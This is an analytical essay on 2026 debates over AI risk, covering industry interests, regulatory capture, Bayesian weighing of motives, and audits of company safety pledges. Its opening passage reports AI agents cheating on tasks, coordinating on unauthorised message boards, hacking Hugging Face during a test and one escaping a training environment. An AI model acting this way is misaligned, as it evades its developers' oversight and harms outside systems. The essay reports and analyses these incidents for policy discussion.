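A sceptic can point out that July's events happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, loosened their safeguards and given them tasks they had little hope of solving. A customer-service agent faces no such conditions. On this view, the incident shows that one company ran a dangerous test badly, and is weak evidence about AI in general.

Amodei answers that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more at all the major AI companies. These incidents rule out the idea that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but we can't tell how common they are without knowing the number of agent runs. The unauthorised messages began in May, during training, before the hacking tests. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September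 after an agent escaped from a training environment, apparently in a separate case.

The sceptic has a stronger case against Amodei's assumption that a future swarm would be about as misaligned as July's. OpenAI identified several causes, including training that had rewarded complex cheating, and has since tightened its controls. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests suggests that such work can succeed.

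But a low average rate of misbehaviour may not be enough, because one agent's misbehaviour can spread. A single agent set up the main message board in July, and others joined once they found it. If one agent in a thousand would start something similar, a company running 50,000 agents would have about 50 that would do so. Developers also have to stop other agents from joining in.

### Would rivals slow down too?

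Berkowitz doubted that companies with so much money at stake would restrain themselves, especially if they weren't sure their competitors would do the same. OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as July's agents.

If only the leading companies slow down, they gain only as much time as their lead over their rivals. Suppose they are *m* months ahead and cut their speed to a fraction *s* of what it was, while their rivals carry on as before. The rivals catch up after *m*/(1 − *s*) months. In that time the leaders make as much progress as they would have made in *sm*/(1 − *s*) months at full speed. The difference is exactly *m*, however much they slow down. A six-month lead therefore gives them six extra months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

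The calculation assumes that rivals' speed doesn't depend on the leaders. If rivals make much of their progress by copying the leaders' methods, a slowdown by the leaders would slow them too and gain more time. Even so, the calculation explains why Amodei and Altman both want shared rules. OpenAI's September pause shows that a company can stop briefly on its own, but OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which shows why a company would hesitate to stop for long.

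### Too little for the danger described?

Other critics think the warnings are too weak. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei's January essay in effect affirmed his commitment to racing and ruled out doing much. By November, Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that reaching it so quickly would probably kill everyone. Someone who believes that will find it strange to ask for slower progress rather than a halt.

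Amodei has changed his position since January and now wants legal speed limits on the same process that Mowshowitz fears. But he opposes a halt, arguing that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first, that people would lose great benefits, and that AI can be built safely. The first two points are about the harm a halt would do. They don't make an American model any less likely to escape its developer's control, so his position depends heavily on the third, which his critics dispute.

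The disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take. If a year or two of work on current models would solve most of the problem, pacing is a sensible compromise between racing and stopping. If it would take ten years, pacing would only delay the same outcome, and Amodei's description of the danger would support a much longer stop than he is willing to recommend. METR can measure how quickly capabilities are growing, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much alignment work remains.

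## Weighing what each speaker stands to gain

Nobody can measure how much alignment work remains, so many people judge the dispute by who profits from each answer. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and Anthropic sells technology that its own chief executive calls dangerous. Several of these interests could favor either answer, though critics on each side treat the other side's interests as obvious.

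### Nvidia's interests

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for about 93% of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If customers put off a tenth of those purchases, Nvidia would lose more than $10 billion of revenue in a quarter.

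Nvidia has also committed large sums in expectation of growth. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to a summary of its filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If orders fell, Nvidia might still have to pay its suppliers.

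Slower frontier development wouldn't necessarily reduce chip orders by much, though. Customers need chips to run the models they already have, and safety work requires them too. Nvidia's Sentry, for example, monitors agents from a separate chip. Nvidia therefore profits from safety measures that require more equipment, but loses from those that require less building. Huang praised safety engineering and rejected a slowdown, which closely fits that interest, but he may also simply believe what he said.

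Exports give Nvidia another reason to play down the danger, because people who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to want limits on chip sales to China. The company opposed the Biden administration's limits on those sales (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*), and its latest sales forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

But Nvidia also gains when Anthropic does well. It agreed to join Google, Microsoft and AMD in investing $26 billion in Anthropic's share sale, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

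### The developers' interests

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times its revenue in the same period of 2025, according to the company's prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It took in another $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Its net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million. In November the company priced its shares at $83, which valued it at more than $1.4 trillion.

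OpenAI has published less. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion.

When a company warns that AI could take over the internet, it also promotes its product as powerful. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic has promoted a potential market of $30 trillion. A market that size makes sense only if AI can do a large share of the world's paid work, and AI that capable could also do a lot of harm. The same belief about capability therefore supports both the sales pitch and the warning. In 2021 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates the power of what it criticises.

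If Amodei meant his September warning to impress investors, it did not obviously work. In August they expected Anthropic to be valued at $2 trillion, but by late October they expected only $1.5–1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Anthropic's growth had slowed in the meantime, so the warning may have had nothing to do with the fall.

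A reputation for caution is valuable to a company that sells mainly to businesses. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to Anthropic's brand, but told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage rules. That would be roughly $2 billion of its $33.24 billion in revenue for the first nine months.

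Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less.

A real slowdown would cost Anthropic much more than stricter safeguards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue grew by about 45% from the second quarter to the third, and losing one quarter of growth at that rate would cost it nearly $8 billion in the following quarter. Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the process whose speed Amodei wants to limit.

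A company that slows AI development alone loses customers to faster rivals. If a law slows every company, customers can't leave for a faster one, and whoever is ahead tends to stay ahead. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to prefer such a law, but it would also prefer one if it sincerely feared a race.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks made the charge most specifically on 30 November, after Amodei's second essay. Amodei had suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Sacks called this obvious regulatory capture. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially when a lab's product is a single family of models.

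A fixed cost doesn't grow with sales. Suppose, using invented numbers, that assessing and auditing one model costs $2 million. A laboratory that releases five models a year would pay $10 million, about 0.06% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A firm that adapts 50 small models for business customers would pay $100 million and might have to close.

Privacy law offers some evidence that this can happen. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that a week after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for those suppliers had become 17% more concentrated, partly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall change had faded by the end of the year.

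This supports Sacks's claim that rules can hurt small firms. But high fixed costs don't show that Amodei wants the rules for that reason or that he exaggerates the danger to get them, both of which the full charge against him requires.

Huang's version is much vaguer. Hong reported that Huang told CBS the warnings made "no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", then added, "I don't know what their motives are". He inferred a hidden motive from his own view that the warnings are baseless. Someone who thinks the danger is real has no reason to accept that inference, so it can't help settle whether the danger is real.

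Other critics want more regulation but don't want the developers to design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the rules would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Karpf would rather the Federal Trade Commission use its existing powers to hold the industry liable for harm.

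Earlier research is a reason to look for capture on both sides. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals over others. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10.

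The study reports what a small group of experts believed, so it can't show how often companies succeeded. But it counts against using "regulatory capture" only for companies that ask for rules. By the experts' standard, a chip maker that persuades a government not to regulate AI could also have captured policy.

### What the developers answer

Amodei's main reply is that the laws Anthropic supports exempt small companies. In January he pointed to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which put their burdens on companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Frazier (2026) replied in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. For example, a large customer might require a start-up to produce the same safety documents.

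The newer federal proposals are more vulnerable to Sacks's objection. In October he criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as a frontier model. Leading models now take about 10²⁷, 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

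A rough calculation suggests that Sacks has a point. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. Training with 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that much. Reaching a limit of 10²⁷ would cost about $1.4 billion on the same chips, which few companies could spend.

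Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). So a large part of his disagreement with Amodei is about the threshold at which the bill applies to a company. If Anthropic accepted a higher threshold, or one that rose over time, it would be much harder to argue that the company wants to burden small rivals.

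The case for a low threshold is that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and alter, which may leave few safeguards in place. The concern is fair, but it weakens the reply about exemptions, because if small models need supervision, some small firms will have to pay for it unless the government pays for the tests.

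Regulatory capture also explains some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits would burden Anthropic little because it already does much of what they would require, but a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict the plan its own growth depends on. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals could have asked for audits alone, though a company confident of its lead might want both.

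### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Altria, which owns Marlboro's maker, Philip Morris, supported the law. Its competitors called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because limits on advertising would make it harder for other brands to challenge Marlboro, the market leader. They may well have been right about Altria's motive, but that motive didn't change the fact that cigarettes cause cancer.

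Independent researchers established that fact about cigarettes, so we can accept it whatever Altria wanted. The speaker's motive also matters much less where there is independent evidence on AI, such as METR's measurements. It matters most when the public has little evidence except the speaker's word. A statement that serves the speaker's interests may still be true, but it is weaker evidence because the speaker might have made it even if it were false.

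Probability can show how much weaker. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that the risk is serious, meaning bad enough to justify slowing down. An AI developer would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious. Because it also gains from warnings, it would issue one with probability 0.6 if the risk isn't serious. After hearing the warning, the reader should put the chance that the risk is serious at:

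(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

A chip maker would deny the danger with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.95 if it isn't. Its denial lowers the original 10% to:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.935 ≈ 8.6%

If the two companies decide independently what to say, someone who hears both of their confident, contradictory statements should end up with an estimate of about 12%, barely different from the one they started with.

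The same invented numbers also show what happens when a company says something unexpected.

| What the reader observes | Probability if the risk is serious | Probability if it isn't | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| The developer doesn't warn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.7% |
| The chip maker denies the danger | 0.8 | 0.95 | 8.6% |
| The chip maker doesn't deny it | 0.2 | 0.05 | 31% |

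A chip maker that didn't deny the danger would therefore give the reader much stronger evidence than one that did. Huang made a few remarks that went slightly against Nvidia's interest. In June he told the Associated Press that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards, according to Boak, and in September he said that laboratories unable to contain their experiments would have to close. But he still rejected the warnings, so these mild concessions shouldn't move anyone's estimate as far as the 31% in the table.

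If a developer were equally likely to warn whether or not the risk was serious, its warning would leave the estimate at 10%. A strong enough motive to warn can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence. But to treat the warning as evidence against the danger, a critic would have to show that the company is more likely to warn when the danger is small, and the fact that it profits from warning doesn't show this.

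Choosing the probabilities is the hard part. A reader who distrusts Anthropic could replace 0.6 with 0.85, and the warning would raise a 10% estimate only to 10.5%. Two people can't use the calculation to determine which figure is right, but they can use it to see exactly where they disagree. They can then look for evidence, such as what the company said before it had anything to sell.

### What costly acts add

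Publishing an essay costs a company very little, whether or not its claims are true. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush didn't expect Amodei's November essay to change Anthropic's revenue or computing costs much in the near term, according to EconoTimes.

An act is better evidence of what someone believes when a person faking that belief would lose by doing it. Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973 using the example of education. Employers can learn something about a worker's ability from a degree, even if the worker learned nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get one. An AI company loses money during a long halt in training whatever it believes. But a company that fears disaster also expects the halt to make disaster less likely, so it has more reason to accept the loss.

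Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer would stop training for six months with probability 0.3 if the risk is serious and 0.03 if it isn't. Seeing it stop would raise the reader's probability that the risk is serious from 10% to 53%, but seeing it carry on would lower it only to about 7.4%, because most developers would carry on either way.

That asymmetry applies to Sacks's September dare to AI companies to slow down without waiting for the government, which Bolt (2026) described in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. A long halt by one laboratory would be strong evidence that its warnings are sincere, but a failure to halt is only weak evidence that they are a bluff. Anthropic's six-week delay in starting to train its next model falls somewhere between a long halt and no halt.

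Anthropic more clearly acted against its commercial interest in its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. In its prospectus Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic evidently will give up business for a principle, but this principle concerns what people do with AI, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether Amodei fears losing control of it.

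Karpf looked for a sacrifice by Amodei and didn't find one, writing that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic (2026) had submitted its draft share-sale document on 1 June, and it continued with the sale after the September essay. It is reasonable to count this against the company, but it isn't decisive, because Amodei would want the money even more if he believes that careful developers have to stay at the frontier.

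OpenAI put off its own share sale, and Altman gave unfinished safety work as one reason. But a company with OpenAI's losses might have waited anyway, and the Milwaukee Sun reported that OpenAI had already filed confidentially and was likely to list in 2027. Because the delay may also have made commercial sense, it is much weaker evidence of what the company believes.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline. Few companies would choose to advertise that, but leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus invites lawsuits, so Anthropic's lawyers would want the warning included even if they thought the risk remote. Mowshowitz thought the document played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. His reading is hard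 to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic uses fear to attract investors, but it also suggests that the company is less frank about the danger when it is selling shares.

Even a very expensive act shows only that a company believes what it says. In the example of the six-month halt, the developer could tell whether the risk was serious. Suppose instead that the halt proves the company's leaders are sincere, but that people like them would have a 90% chance of believing the risk was serious if it was, and a 50% chance if it wasn't. The halt should then raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the risk is serious from 10% to only about 17%.

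A figure as high as 0.5 is plausible. According to Frazier, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it didn't take the dangers seriously enough, and he then built a company that attracted people who shared his concern. Many of them would probably be worried even if the risk were small. Frazier adds that Amodei's financial stake could indirectly affect his analysis without any dishonesty.

Huang may be just as sincere. He ran Nvidia for 33 years while engineers solved one hard problem after another, and someone with that experience would probably expect them to solve this one too, whether or not they could.

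## Checking safety pledges against what companies did

Even sincere people can fail to keep promises, so what a company did is worth checking even if you trust its leaders. AI companies have made many safety pledges since 2023. Some are precise enough to check, and companies have already failed to keep a few.

### How to check a pledge

A reader can check a safety pledge by starting with its exact words, because summaries tend to drop conditions. The next step is to list the promised acts that an outsider could observe, with a date for each. The reader can then look for public evidence that the company did them and record each promise as kept, broken or unknown. The last step is to compare the pledge's current text with the original, since a company can weaken a pledge and then keep the weaker version.

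AI companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone could check whether a company had published one before the summit. The same companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below a threshold. Outsiders can check that only if a company publishes both a measurable threshold and its measurements. If either is missing, the company's compliance should be recorded as "unknown".

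Suppose a company made *N* promises. Outsiders can confirm that it kept *K* of them, and they can't tell about another *U*. Then:

*K*/*N* ≤ share of promises kept ≤ (*K* + *U*)/*N*

If a company made ten promises and is known to have kept five and broken one, with the other four unknown, it has kept between 50% and 90% of them. A scorer who counts "unknown" as "broken" reports only the lower figure.

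### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

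The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to a new model less powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version set deadlines for the eight commitments, which were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which they split into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

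The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Nvidia scored 50.0%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspected that they suited the first group's businesses better.

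The weakest area was the security of model weights. The average score there was 17% according to the paper's summary, but 22.9% according to its results section. The lower figure fits the other details. Each of the 16 companies was scored on three indicators, so 48 points were available. Eleven companies got no points, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest with two each. The other two companies must have got one point each, which makes the total 8 out of 48, or 17%.

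That low score doesn't show that the companies left their models unprotected. They have a good reason to keep security details private, since publishing them could help thieves, and only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. If every missing point reflects a lack of public information, the true score could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

Other scores are probably too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but many passed automatically because they made neither. The eight that made either averaged 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also used only what companies published about themselves, so a leak or a newspaper investigation couldn't lower a company's score.

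### How two fair graders can disagree

The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores. If each gave a point about half the time, chance alone would produce agreement on about half the scores, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The wording of the pledges explains much of the disagreement.

In part of the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally" to "protecting children". Meta works with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, and with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But it also encrypts messages on its platforms in a way that prevents it from detecting child exploitation in them.

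One grader could give Meta the point because the pledge is general and Meta took real steps towards it. Another could refuse because a company doesn't protect children overall if it also makes their abusers harder to find. With the same facts, they disagree about whether the pledge requires some helpful acts or a good overall result.

Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point, as they did for any company that took constructive steps, even if it also undermined them. Under the stricter rule, Meta would have scored 19 out of 30 (63.3%) instead of 20 (66.7%) and fallen behind Amazon, with which it was tied. A narrower pledge would have made the score depend less on the choice of rule. Meta could, for instance, have promised to test by a certain date whether its image generator would produce sexual images of children, and to publish the results.

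### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies had agreed to them when the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024, and four joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

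METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which companies have published a safety framework. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia, which calls its framework a frontier AI risk assessment, made and kept a pledge to plan for severe risks while Huang, its CEO, was telling the public that the worst of them were nonsense. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

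The remaining six, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had published nothing. Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Both were original signatories, so they were 16 months late by then, and "broken" is the right entry for them.

The entry for nearly every company is "unknown" on the promise not to build models above the threshold. Each company chooses its own threshold, and the Future of Life Institute found that the published ones are rarely numerical. A company could stay below its threshold by having good safeguards or by setting the threshold very high.

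In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has analysed how closely these mirror the Seoul commitments. The companies promised measures such as safety testing, data security and more transparency, but mostly gave no dates or measurable results, so outsiders can confirm very little.

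DeepSeek and Alibaba also have no published framework, and the Future of Life Institute marked them down for it. But they didn't break the Seoul pledge, because they never signed it. Zhipu did sign, so its failure to publish a framework is worse in one respect. A grade for safety practices doesn't show whether a company broke a promise, which matters to anyone deciding whose word to trust.

Chinese developers also work under binding national rules, including government review of some public AI services before launch. A Chinese company may therefore do tests that it never describes in a voluntary document. The Future of Life Institute gave its graders a summary of Chinese regulation for this reason.

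### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six area averages.

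| Company | Overall | Points | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
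| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. Reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy. Those three scored above the rest mainly because they do more safety research and support more outside researchers.

Some of the graders have taken public positions in the dispute. David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Stuart Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's own open letter that year calling for a pause. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute chose graders without conflicts of interest, and holding an opinion isn't a financial conflict. But Huang would probably have graded the same evidence very differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check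 how much any one grader affected the result.

Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. Companies can gain credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Both indicators are part of the information sharing area, and leaving out that whole area would lower Anthropic's score from 2.66 to about 2.5, OpenAI's from 2.28 to about 2.2 and Google DeepMind's from 2.01 to about 1.9. The three companies would stay in the same order, so these two indicators can't explain their ranking.

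A more serious objection is that the index mostly grades what companies disclose. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or only discloses little, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

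OpenAI's case shows both the weakness and the value of this approach. The July edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month that its agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, so good documents evidently didn't guarantee good monitoring. But the same edition had criticised OpenAI for finishing outside tests only after its models were broadly used inside the company, and urged it to assess the risks of internal use earlier. The graders had noticed that OpenAI paid too little attention to what its models might do before release, which is when the attack happened.

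*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, explicitly measures disclosure. It scores companies out of 100 for what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after release.

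According to Stanford University (2025), the 13 companies were in three groups that scored around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM highest. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, noted that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, so part of the drop may come from harder questions. The researchers also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and adding secretive companies lowers an average even if the other companies' scores stay the same.

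Who wrote a company's report may also have affected its score, since a company can include facts that outsiders would have trouble finding. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the index team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

IBM's result shows why transparency shouldn't be treated as a substitute for safety. IBM came first in this transparency index, but it scored only 53.3% on the White House commitments, scored zero on the security of model weights, and hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. Its models are also much less capable than those of the leading companies, so it can probably reveal more about them without helping a rival or an attacker.

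Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top three places, in different orders, in Wang and colleagues' study and the Future of Life Institute's index. This is some evidence that they keep more of their promises than other companies do, but it is weakened by both projects' heavy reliance on what companies say about themselves.

### Pledges that companies missed or rewrote

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years, to automate alignment research. Because the pledge covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, it was a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

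When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Jeremy Kahn later reported in Fortune, citing about six people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more. When OpenAI dissolved the team, it said it was integrating the work into its wider research.

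On this evidence OpenAI broke its promise to the team, though most of it comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI could still argue that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts, and the four years don't end until July 2027. A published figure for the computing power it has used on alignment would settle the question. Wang and colleagues didn't give OpenAI the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, one of only five points it missed.

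Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, although it had agreed in 2023 to publish reports on its significant new public models. It published a short card on 16 April. Google said the March release was experimental and that it had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

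Google's explanation might satisfy the pledge's wording, since nobody had defined a "significant release". It doesn't fit the pledge's purpose well, because the public could already use the model, and labeling it "experimental" doesn't prevent misuse. I would record the model card as three weeks late.

xAI published a draft framework on the day the French summit opened and promised a revised version within three months. It let that deadline pass in May 2025 without a public explanation, released its Grok 4 model in July, and published the finished framework on 20 August. A year later the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. The company had belatedly kept its promise to publish, but a framework that doesn't affect releases protects nobody.

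Anthropic's most important pledge was in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out stricter safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

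Anthropic keeps a public log of revisions to its safety pledges, which makes them unusually easy to check. In October 2024 it admitted some small failures, including finishing a set of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

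Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself. For the third, it cited a judgement by the RAND research institute that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes a list of safety goals it calls "nonbinding".

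In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think this amounts to breaking its commitments. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the company had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. But any company can do that, and the original pledge was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to continue.

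"Rewritten" seems a fairer entry than "broken", because Anthropic changed the policy openly and hasn't admitted training a model when the old text required it to stop. The timing still counts against Anthropic, because it removed the commitment just as it might have started to matter. Two weeks earlier, the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross an important threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that it was becoming hard to be confident of this.

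Anthropic's defenders can reply that leaving an impossible promise in the document would have been worse. If the safeguards really need government help, a company that kept the old text would eventually have had to stop while its rivals continued, or quietly interpret the text so it could carry on. But this is also an argument against having relied on the pledge.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, the policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model with more than a "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing a "high"-risk one if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The change was smaller than it sounds because the 2023 version measured risk *after* safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to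 medium.

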